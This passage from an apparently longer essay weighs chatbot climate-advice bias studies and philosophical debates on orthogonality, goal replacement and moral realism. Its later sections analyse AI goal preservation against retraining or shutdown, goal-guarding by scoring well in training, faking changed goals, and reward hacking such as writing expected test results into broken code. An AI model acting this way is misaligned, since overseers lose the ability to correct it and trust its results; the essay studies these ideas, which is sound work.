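When a model's answers shift with the user's stated role, Kunkel and colleagues treat the shift as sycophancy, but some of the shift may come from the model predicting the user's own answers. Many of the statements are in the first person, including one about getting upset when environmentalists dictate how to live. If the user has just introduced himself as a liberal politician, predicting how he would answer is a reasonable reading of the task. The researchers rely on such predictions in another test, where the user describes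 himself as belonging to one of five groups in the German population, such as committed environmentalists or opponents of climate policy. The model scores better the closer its answers are to that group's actual survey answers, so the same change of answer can count as sycophancy in one test and accuracy in the other.

The role tests also used only the two attitude scores, so they don't show whether a finance director who asks how often to fly gets gentler advice than a campaigner does. For the planning system, that would be more important to know than the scores, because a government that dislikes rationing can say so in its request.

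### Why the two studies can both be right

Van der Ven's team asked chatbots to propose solutions, while Kunkel and colleagues mostly asked models to react to prewritten statements and choices. People also behave differently in these two situations. Someone who would agree with a statement about flying less may talk only about solar panels when a friend asks what should be done about the climate.

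The difference can't be explained entirely by van der Ven asking about society and Kunkel and colleagues about showers and cars, because five of the ten outlook statements are about economic growth, living standards or reorganising the economy. One is that only a fundamental change in the economic system and way of life can solve environmental problems. A model that scores 8 out of 10 for outlook must have averaged at least 6 on these five statements, which is on the green side of the midpoint, even if it gave the greenest possible answer to the other five. So a model could lean towards agreeing that the economy needs to change and still leave this out of its own list of solutions. Agreeing is easy when the model only has to give a number and doesn't have to explain what the change would involve.

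The age of the models may also explain part of the difference. Newer models may be greener in open conversation too, although Earth Hero's informal check found little evidence of this. Putting van der Ven's 14 prompts to the models that Kunkel and colleagues tested would show whether they are.

If the format does matter this much, the planning system might support the restriction plan without ever proposing it. An official who asked how to halve emissions would get a list of heat pumps and power lines. An official already considering flight rationing could ask whether it was a good idea and get a fairly favourable reply. That would be useful to the second official, but some people hope that AI will itself propose what is right, even when nobody wants to hear it.

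### Is cautious advice biased?

Van der Ven argues that modest proposals are far too slow to prevent environmental crises and that the chatbots' answers obscure the responsibility of powerful organisations. He thinks the format makes this worse because a chatbot gives one authoritative answer, which readers may take for a neutral summary of everything known.

*A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* links this caution to something like an efficiency bias. To compare options, an AI system has to turn different kinds of value into measures it can rank, which makes a disagreement about justice look like a technical problem with a best answer. For example, if a village objects to losing its fields to a solar farm, the system may count the objection only as a slightly higher cost per tonne of carbon saved. Chatbots' answers can lean this way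 even when their facts are right. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a research review by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), notes a possible bias towards scientific and technical ways of describing climate change.

But an answer can only be biased compared with some better answer, and it isn't obvious what that would be. Researchers disagree, for example, about degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less. Supporters argue that growth cancels out much of the benefit of cleaner technology and that emissions are falling too slowly. Opponents reply that a shrinking economy would destroy jobs and the tax revenue that pays for clean power, and that voters would soon end it. A chatbot that recommended degrowth as the solution would therefore be taking a side.

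A chatbot that never mentions degrowth isn't neutral either, because the reader never learns that there is a dispute. A fair answer to an open-ended question about climate change would include the idea and the main reasons people reject it, so the omission van der Ven found is a real fault. The fault is smaller for soil erosion, because a farmer wants to know about cover crops and a short answer has to leave out nearly everything else.

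The word "incremental" also covers proposals that have little in common. Van der Ven counts wider use of sustainable technologies among the soft measures, yet Britain's official path, which relies mainly on such technologies, would more than halve emissions in about twelve years. That would be an enormous change, even if most people kept their cars and holidays. But if public education works as badly as van der Ven believes, a chatbot that keeps recommending it is wrong whatever one thinks about economic growth. This is the strongest part of his case, because it depends on evidence about what works rather than on how radical a good answer ought to be.

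According to DUB's *AI as a climate ally?*, Jan Broersen sees the moderation as a strength. He argues that language models can be more reliable than individual people because they learn from so much text that extreme views get smoothed out. He also hopes that chatbots will steer citizens and politicians towards more ambitious climate policies. The article criticises him and calls the models' objectivity an illusion.

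Broersen's two hopes are hard to reconcile. Smoothing out extremes produces ambitious advice only if most of the training text is already ambitious. Otherwise, it removes pioneering ideas along with crank ones. Kunkel and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained on past text is less likely to suggest solutions the text doesn't contain. But that can't fully explain why models tend not to raise degrowth, since people have written a great deal about it. Either the models have learned that most lists of solutions omit it, or post-training has discouraged them from raising it. Neither study's results can distinguish between these explanations.

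Researchers could test a model for bias without first settling who is right about growth. They could ask it the same open question many times, changing only who is asking, and compare the solutions it lists. If it tells a campaigner about degrowth and a finance director about efficient lighting, at least one of those answers doesn't reflect expert opinion, which is the same whoever asks.

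## Could intelligence alone lead a system to reject the goals it was trained on?

People who hope that AI will overcome its training usually have in mind a system far more intelligent than the chatbots in these studies. They expect such a system to eventually examine its own goals and choose better ones. The usual objection to expecting this kind of goal replacement is the orthogonality thesis.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

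In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that an agent could have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An AI could use this skill to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach, and becoming more skilful would not give an AI that counts sand a reason to stop.

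This definition deliberately leaves out wisdom. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance at booking his dental appointments on Tuesdays.

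The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for exceptions. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He therefore defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

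Armstrong thinks this is hard to deny. If no highly intelligent system could have the goal of selling as much grid software as possible, whatever the harm, then a society that spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build one with that goal would fail. The society couldn't even pursue the goal effectively itself. Armstrong thinks this last consequence goes against everything we know about human nature, and it is hard to believe.

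These claims are all about what is possible, and they leave open what is likely. A brilliant surgeon could care only about her fees, but that doesn't tell us how many surgeons do. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system any particular goal. Elsewhere in the paper, he claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim needs its own evidence, and it looks less obvious now than it did in 2012, since developers have built chatbots that at least talk as if they had human values, though talking this way doesn't show that those values are their final goals.

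Armstrong also sets aside how goals change over time and argues only that intelligent agents with bad goals can exist. His version of the thesis would still be true if a system started with a commercial goal and lost it while becoming more intelligent. So a hopeful person could accept the thesis and would only need to show that intelligence usually pushes a system towards better goals.

### Can a general intelligence question its goals?

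In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear superhuman AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say AI would escape human control, they imagine a general intelligence, like a human mind but better, that can think about anything. When they say it could have any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can be combined with any goal, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. They doubt that the thesis holds for general intelligence, because a general intelligence could also think about whether its goals were any good.

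Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. In the frightening stories, such a program realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To have any of these thoughts, it has to consider the world beyond the board. Yet in the same stories it never realises that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

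The planning system would be in a similar position. If it can predict that a minister will reject rationing because of an election next spring, it can presumably also evaluate whether it should be selling software to the minister.

Müller and Cannon consider four objections to this conclusion. A superintelligent system might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so something more intelligent than people should be able to as well.

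In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever human minds can. He also accepts that it would act on any new goals, since an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but expects it to revise its final goals rarely or never, except in special situations.

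His reason is that a system needs some standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and the standard it has is its present goal. Suppose an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its present goal would nearly always lead to more. Häggström's exception is a kind of blackmail, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

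He applies the same reasoning to the Go program. It could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone is bad even if doing so doesn't affect its results. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the thought is false, and an intelligent system is good at avoiding false beliefs. If "bad" means "causes more suffering than pleasure", the program can recognize that the thought is true and carry on, because it was never trying to reduce suffering.

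When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip-maker couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström replied that its goal would then not have been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer protects the thesis, but if any system that abandons a final goal never really had it, no observation could ever count as goal replacement. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, since he assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

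His relabelling also makes little difference to a government using the planning system. If training had produced the goal "sell software until you find something worthier", the system would one day stop selling software, as the hopeful people predicted. The government would need to know what the system counts as worthier. Müller and Cannon make a good case that a general intelligence could ask whether its goals are worth having, but they give much less reason to expect any particular answer.

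### What people do when they change their goals

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people change their goals. They think even someone brought up to care about nothing but paperclips could reflect on this and stop. If people can do it, a more intelligent system should be able to do it more easily.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung offers two replies. The first is that people's final goals may be basic biological drives, and nobody reasons their way out of wanting to eat or breathe. This isn't very convincing, because it would make everything else people live for, including their children, a means of getting food and oxygen. Hunger strikers also refuse to eat for the sake of a cause, although they still feel hungry. His second reply is that AI systems are very different from people, and that training may fix an AI's goals independently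 of its ability to reason.

Häggström suspects that people change their goals so readily because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. In his view, they are confused and try one way of life after another until something suits them. He thinks an AI with a single clear goal would not need to do this. The closest human equivalent he can find to such an AI is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose.

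Suppose a lawyer for a tobacco company resigns after her father gets lung cancer. She loved her father before he became ill, and she probably already believed that it was wrong to help make people sick. His illness made her connect these things with her job. She put one of her values above another, which is bias correction rather than goal replacement. It is much harder to find a person who abandoned all her values and reasoned her way to new ones with no basis in the old. Even a religious convert has often been looking for something, such as forgiveness or company.

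If most human changes of heart are like the lawyer's, they support only the hope that a system would correct its biases. Today's language models learn from millions of writers and many raters, so they are probably more like the lawyer than the paperclip-maker. But what they decided on reflection would depend on which of their values were strongest. A system trained mainly on sales could reflect on the conflict between honesty and commission and decide to give up honesty.

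Intelligent, reflective people don't all end up with the same values. Armstrong points out that famous scientists have ranged from the very humanitarian, such as Charles Darwin, to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. These examples are too few to establish whether intelligent people are kinder on average, but they show that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. Anyone who thinks higher intelligence would guarantee it has to explain why.

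### Does learning about the world include learning morality?

According to Dung, refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals, and the ability to question goals is not enough. The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closer to meeting this demand. He suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning what the world is like and learning to respond to what matters ethically, such as whether someone is getting hurt. Engineers who removed one might then seriously damage the other, whereas if ethics were a component added to a finished intelligence, they could remove it without making the system less intelligent.

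Railton starts from how children learn. The people who look after a baby are the most important part of her surroundings, so she has to learn to predict them. She gradually learns what they want, see and believe, and that this can differ from what she does. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harms someone. Railton thinks AI systems might learn what matters ethically through similar general-purpose learning, much as they have learned the structure of language without anyone programming in the grammar. In a talk abstract included in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, he describes how foraging animals also learn models of their surroundings that combine facts with evaluations, such as where a path leads and whether it is worth taking.

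Railton finds further support in people who lack this sensitivity. Real psychopaths, unlike the cold geniuses often seen in films, tend to have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and they are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves. Manipulative people with better self-control can do well for a long time by taking advantage of more trusting people. In trust games, where one player hands over money in the hope of getting some back, manipulative people are more likely to choose the purely selfish strategy that economists call rational. No known human community consists mostly of people who play that way. Railton thinks the communities that are best at gaining knowledge depend on cooperation. He compares them to self-driving cars that share what they learn on the road, and so learn faster than they would if each kept its data to gain an advantage over the others.

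Railton proposes that if there is such a connection, sensitivity to ethics could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But if he is right, developers would tend to get a fairly decent system without trying, and a ruthless one would be hard to build. That would matter more to the public than whether a ruthless one is possible in principle.

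Dung replies that arguments of this kind confuse moral understanding with moral motivation. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world, always give the right answer about what someone ought to do, and still care only about paperclips. A good confidence trickster already comes close to this, because he has to understand what his victim hopes for and fears but doesn't care about the victim's welfare.

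This doesn't fully answer Railton, who means by ethical sensitivity an ability to respond appropriately as well as to notice. A system with that ability would give other people's goals some weight of their own. But his evidence about infants mainly shows that an intelligent system has to model what other people want, which it could do without giving their wishes any weight. The evidence about psychopaths is also weaker than it looks, because a single fault in human brain development might damage both sympathy and impulse control even if neither depends on the other. An AI with no sympathy would not necessarily have that fault.

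The advantages of cooperation don't show that a system would reject its trained goals either, because any system has a reason to cooperate as long as it benefits, whatever its final goal. Armstrong observes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. For example, self-driving cars from rival companies might share data about icy roads for years and stop as soon as one company had collected enough.

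### The argument from moral truth

Dung's distinction between knowing and caring would be no use if moral knowledge always came with the motivation to act on it. Some philosophers think it does, and their view can be turned into an argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, which means that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks.
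2. A superintelligence would know these moral truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

Philosophers call premise 1 moral realism and premise 3 moral internalism. Externalists reject premise 3 because they think a person can sincerely judge that she ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to do so. Dung takes the argument from an earlier paper by Häggström, who doesn't believe it himself. Häggström calls the combination of views it requires the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if this combination were true, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail, because the paperclip-maker would no longer have to judge every goal by the number of paperclips.

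Even then, an agent can be motivated to do something and still not do it. Many smokers sincerely want to give up but keep smoking. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI could have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivated it to do. The premises lead to good behaviour only if premise 3 means that moral knowledge compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act, which is how Häggström states it. Fewer philosophers would accept this stronger version of the premise.

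Dung cites a large 2020 survey of professional philosophers on how many accept the ordinary versions of moral realism and internalism. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 44.80% favoured externalism.

Multiplying the first two figures does not give the argument's chance of being right. The product, about 27%, would be the share of specialists who hold both views only if realists were exactly as likely as everyone else to be internalists, and Dung thinks they are less likely. That makes sense, because if a moral truth is a fact like the height of a mountain, it is easy to imagine someone knowing it and not caring. Philosophers who think that moral judgements express attitudes can much more easily explain why the judgements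 motivate people.

If the same people answered both questions, the two percentages show only that between 6.5% and 41.2% of them hold both views. The minimum assumes that the two groups overlap as little as possible (65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53), and the maximum assumes that every internalist is also a realist. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of realists were internalists, about 20% of the specialists would hold both views.

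Even if we knew the true overlap, we would not know the probability that the argument is sound, because the share of experts who hold a view is only some evidence that it is true. The survey also didn't ask about premise 2, although Dung says that few philosophers today doubt that we can know moral truths if there are any. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might be neither, so these internalists can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion.

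Dung nevertheless grants the strong form of internalism in premise 3 and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but has never felt the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say that when she tells a student "you ought to keep your promise", she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. Perhaps she only means that other people call this a duty. On their view, she lacks the motivation that a moral judgement requires, however intelligent she is.

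A superintelligence could be like the professor. It might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. According to strong internalism, this would show only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

His reply reveals that the argument depends on two meanings of "know". A superintelligence would probably know the moral truths in the sense of being able to give the right answers, but the professor shows that it might not care about them. If knowing them instead means making sincere judgements in the internalist's sense, the system would be motivated, but we can no longer assume that intelligence is enough for knowledge. Bostrom had already allowed for something like this, writing that even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would act on them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty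 full understanding requires.

A realist can reply that a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people at everything, so it should have that faculty too. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent version of Parfit's man would notice that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. But it isn't clear what would make him notice. His plans work, his preferences don't contradict each other, and he is right about how much pain he will feel on Tuesday. A mistake in arithmetic would eventually lead him to a contradiction or a wrong prediction, but his strange attitude to Tuesdays may never do so. We can't tell whether intelligence could correct it without knowing how anybody discovers what is worth caring about, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

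For this reason, Häggström thinks we should give the Moral Realism Tall Order some probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk from a badly designed superintelligence without removing it. As a system reflects, its goals can be pictured as moving through a space of possible goals. The system could settle almost anywhere in that space if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas all systems end up at the same point if the Tall Order is right. Based on a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström also describes a possibility between these two, in which there might be a limited number of points where a reflective system could settle, some good and some terrible. Developers could then influence where a system settled by choosing its starting goals, so its training might still determine the outcome even if it abandoned the goals it was trained on.

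### Do language models absorb values along with knowledge?

Most of this debate concerns imaginary agents with one fixed goal, and language models are not obviously like that. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. People's values affect which words they write, so a model that learns to predict their text learns the values together with the facts. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", as people would.

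Heylighen also argues that an intelligent system couldn't do without such values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a typical game of about 60 turns can go about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possibilities. No computer could examine them all, so a system has to work out what is relevant without examining everything, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. Heylighen believes that living things solve it with values, which make an animal notice a snake and ignore most pebbles. Language models solve it by considering only plausible continuations, and he thinks human values have already shaped what counts as plausible.

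According to Heylighen, an AI whose only goal was to maximise paperclips would lose this advantage, because it would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory might propose clever new materials, but he says there is zero probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

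Müller and Cannon imagine a system that outgrows its training. Heylighen's hope is different. He thinks that a model gets decent values from its training, and that it has what he calls "acquired preferences" rather than goals of its own with which to rebel. If he is right, a very capable language model might well correct a commercial bias, but only because people had written so much about honesty and fairness, rather than through intelligence alone.

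The argument doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, and how companies currently build chatbots can't show that other kinds are impossible. The frame problem would rule out some of them if only human values could solve it, but chess suggests otherwise. Programs such as AlphaZero, which Müller and Cannon describe as superintelligent at their games, play far better than any person. They avoid examining 10<sup>88</sup> games by learning which moves are promising, and winning is the only goal they need. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work in one narrow area and don't carry over to the open world. That may be so, but it shows only that a general system needs some sense of what is relevant. A skilled salesman can judge what is relevant to a sale without sharing his customers' values.

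Heylighen is more convincing about what is likely. Since developers start with human text, their systems are probably much closer to human values than a random choice from all possible minds would be. But that text includes the values of people who sell things, and later training changes how a model uses what it has learned. The models in Wu and colleagues' payday-loan test had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about the misery such loans cause, and all but one still usually recommended the lenders. Heylighen acknowledges that user feedback selects for submissive and sycophantic models, but he also cites research suggesting that models get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. On Dung's view, that would be a gain in knowledge, which might not change the models' goals.

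Heylighen also gives a reason to doubt that such a model would favour uncomfortable solutions. He argues that when several values compete, each limits the others, so the system avoids solutions that are extreme by any single standard. On climate change, for example, he expects a model to list various strategies, or at best combine them, without choosing one as the best. He regards this as a strength. If asked how to halve emissions, such a system would probably recommend much of the technology plan and a little rationing. It would recommend this mix because of the values it had absorbed, and it might be wrong if the situation required something drastic.

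### Would doing what is right be uncomfortable?

Even if one of these arguments for goal replacement is sound, and the planning system abandons its commercial goal and does whatever is morally right, people would not necessarily find the result uncomfortable, because that depends on what is right.

The outcome could be far worse for people than uncomfortable. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which the moral truth is that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A system that acted on this would try to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so the system would have a reason to replace them. Bostrom considered a compromise in which the AI would convert nearly all of the accessible universe but leave people the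 Milky Way. Müller and Cannon, who are fairly hopeful that a superintelligence could revise its goals, think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might reach this conclusion. They add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

The moral truth could also be quite undemanding. One of Häggström's other examples of an objective morality is the Ten Commandments, which forbid stealing and lying about one's neighbour but have no rule about short flights or beef. A system that followed them might object to a misleading sales pitch but not to people flying on holiday.

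Between these extremes, the choice between the two climate plans depends on moral questions that people already argue about. If the suffering of people in later centuries counts as much as ours, and the restriction plan is the more certain way to prevent it, the system should recommend rationing. If it is wrong to monitor people's journeys without their consent, and the technology plan would cut emissions as much, the system should recommend the technology plan, as a system with a profit bias would.

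## Why might a system keep its trained goals, and are they the goals its developers meant?

Even if there are moral truths, a system would need a reason to give up its final goals for them. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the standard argument that it would usually have a reason to keep its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI would have unless its designers counteracted them, including tendencies to improve itself and to protect its goals from change. He called these tendencies "drives", which Bostrom finds misleading because the word suggests an urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out tax returns, even though they do it to avoid trouble.

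### How a system would judge a change of goals

Suppose the planning system's goal is to earn money for its company, next year as well as today. Next year's earnings will depend partly on what the system does then, and it will act on whatever goals it has at that point. It will probably earn more if its goal is still to earn money than if its goal has changed. So it has a reason today not to change its goal and to stop anyone else from changing it.

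Bostrom applies this only to final goals. A system should drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better means to its final goal, so the planner could switch from selling grid software to selling ration cards. He also thinks keeping its goals could be more important to a program than survival. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as the copies that continue share its goals.

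Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, turn the argument into a rule. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it.) A rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off by the one it has now. In symbols, a system with utility function *U* should adopt a new one, *V*, only when

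$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{adopt } V\,] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{keep } U\,]$$

As in Häggström's paperclip example, a system deciding whether to replace its present goal, *U*, with another goal, *V*, judges both options by *U*. The merits of *V* therefore count only if *U* already gives weight to them.

In an example with invented numbers, the planning system has been ranking plans by the money they bring in, and it evaluates a switch to ranking them by public welfare. Over ten years, it predicts that the profit ranking would produce 100 units of profit and 50 of welfare, while the welfare ranking would produce 60 of profit and 200 of welfare.

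| Ranking | Profit | Welfare | Value to a system that wants only profit | Value to a system that weighs both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By profit | 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| By welfare | 60 | 200 | 60 | 130 |

A system whose only goal is profit keeps the profit ranking, even though it predicts that the other ranking would do four times as much for the public. A system that weighs profit and welfare equally switches, because switching scores 130 and keeping the old ranking scores 75. Both systems make the same forecasts, so intelligence doesn't explain the difference. If profit has a share *p* of the weight, keeping the old ranking scores 50 + 50*p* and switching scores 200 − 140*p*. The system switches whenever *p* is below about 79%, so with these numbers even a fairly weak concern for welfare is enough.

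Switching here corrects a bias without replacing the system's goals, because welfare was already one of them. A more capable system might find a third ranking that yields 90 units of profit and 180 of welfare. The system with equal weights would prefer that ranking, which it would score at 135, and the system that optimizes only for profit would still reject it.

Better forecasts can change the behaviour of the profit-only system too. They might show that clients who feel cheated don't come back, so the welfare ranking would earn 110 units of profit instead of 60. The system would then adopt the welfare ranking at once, but only as an instrumental goal. It would return to the old ranking for a client who had nowhere else to go.

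### When changing goals pays

Bostrom lists several situations in which a system would have a reason to change its final goals. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion. Part of its goal might take so much storage, and be so unlikely ever to matter, that the system does better by deleting it. In his other cases, other agents may refuse to deal with a system they don't trust, or may want it to have different goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, adds that criminal AI systems might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison.

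Miller and colleagues concentrate on cases involving other agents. In one of their examples, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, and the AI promises her a reward for being nice. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she is mean, and the AI ends up worse off than if it could have made a binding promise. If it could visibly rewrite its goals so that breaking a promise was bad in itself, Alice would believe its promise, and the AI would achieve even its old goals better.

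An AI with a good reputation can sometimes win a partner's trust without rewriting its goals. But Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that can rewrite its goals has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can cheat one partner and then show the next that it has made itself trustworthy.

A change of this kind helps the AI only if it cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make one. If it faced a few strong rivals, it would probably adjust its goals somewhat. If it were one of many equals, all barely able to survive, it would give up nearly everything it originally valued and adopt goals that made its rivals treat it well.

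Miller and colleagues also imagine an AI that wants only paperclips. It expects its programmers to switch it off and knows they won't believe a promise to look after them, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it adds the wishes of the rest of humanity, because anyone it didn't care about would have good reason to fear it. Paperclips, the programmers and the rest of humanity then each get a third of the weight. The AI no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

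So a selfish system has at least one way to reason itself into better goals, and intelligence would help it see the advantage. But this depends on the programmers being able to check that it has really changed its goals. Developers currently have no reliable way to verify a large model's goals, so the system might do just as well by pretending to have changed them.

The planning system depends mostly on the company that owns it and the governments that buy its plans. If they can punish it for unwelcome advice, it benefits from adopting goals they like, and its advice would probably become more comfortable.

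### Systems without one fixed goal

The argument so far assumes a system with a definite goal that it consults when deciding what to do. Omohundro thinks self-improving systems will become like this because they will be driven to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, but humans have not become like this.

People sometimes change their values on purpose. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child. She may not particularly like children, but she expects to love this one for its own sake once it is born. Judged only by what she cares about now, she would be losing sleep for years for a goal she doesn't have yet. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become someone who loves a child, or may want experiences that would also change her values.

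A language model may not have one fixed goal either. Suppose the planning system is most honest when a client asks for a comparison and most inclined to promote grid software when a client mentions a budget. If someone asked whether it would like to lose its habit of promoting grid software, it might say yes in one conversation and no in another. It would have no single current goal to judge the change by, so the goal-preservation argument gives no reason to expect it to protect the habit.

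A system that did have firm goals might try to protect them from further training, which could change them. According to the goal-guarding hypothesis, it could do this by scoring well. If it already gave the highest-scoring answers, further training would have little to correct. In the strict version of the hypothesis, its goals would then stop changing. In a looser version, they would change too little to matter by the system's own standards.

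This is a theory about what could happen. One reason to doubt it is that training may not be able to improve a system's skills without also changing its goals. A planner that secretly preferred drastic plans, but wrote thousands of moderate ones to score well in training, might start to prefer moderate plans, as people who take a job only for the money sometimes come to care about the work.

### Is the training objective the goal?

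Dung thinks it is roughly right that a system trained by reinforcement learning will go on pursuing its training objective if it keeps the goals it got from training. Developers can train such a system to excel at almost any reward function (the rule that scores what it does), even one as simple as the score in a video game. Sometimes a system learns to collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles forever. Its behaviour follows the score even when the score makes no sense, so the score seems to be its final goal.

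Dung doesn't claim much more than this. He uses "goal" only to describe a pattern in a system's behaviour. He leaves open whether many different reward functions could teach the wide range of skills a superintelligence would need. If only a few could, a system with those skills could have only certain goals. He is also unsure whether the conclusion applies to systems that learn in other ways.

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, sees reward very differently. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes a system during training whether or not the system wants reward. When an action earns reward, training strengthens whatever in the system led to that action. The system doesn't need to think about reward for this to work, just as someone can learn to love pizza without ever thinking about the brain's reward circuits.

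He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and moving it to the bin, because the AI was doing these things just before the press. Eventually the AI learns what the button does. If it seized the button and kept pressing, it would train itself to press buttons and lose interest in rubbish. An AI that wants rubbish in bins would judge this outcome by its present goal and leave the button alone, which is the same goal-preservation argument.

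Many different goals can earn the same reward, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's red barn example. Turner gives the example of an AI that earns reward only by reaching the one red object around. Its training then favours reaching red things as strongly as earning reward. He therefore thinks an AI is more likely to end up wanting something that regularly accompanied reward than wanting reward itself.

The answer may depend on the learning method. Some textbook methods calculate how much reward each situation can lead to, even if the reward is very far away. Turner remarks that if people learned this way, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would have to travel across the world to get it. He thinks real-world systems don't explore thoroughly enough for this to happen. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern disagreed and argued that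 reward is the target for a broad range of methods.

In a follow-up essay, Turner says he now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system would pursue reward for its own sake, though he still doesn't expect this to arise spontaneously from ordinary training. He had assumed that a system would acquire its main goals before it learned anything about reward. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about earning reward that training can strengthen. That text also includes many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward at any cost, and the model might imitate them.

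In the same essay, he distinguishes two behaviours that people call "reward hacking". The first is satisfying a scorer in an unintended way, which models often do, for instance by writing the expected test results into a program that doesn't work. The second is wanting the reward signal itself and trying to increase it directly. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

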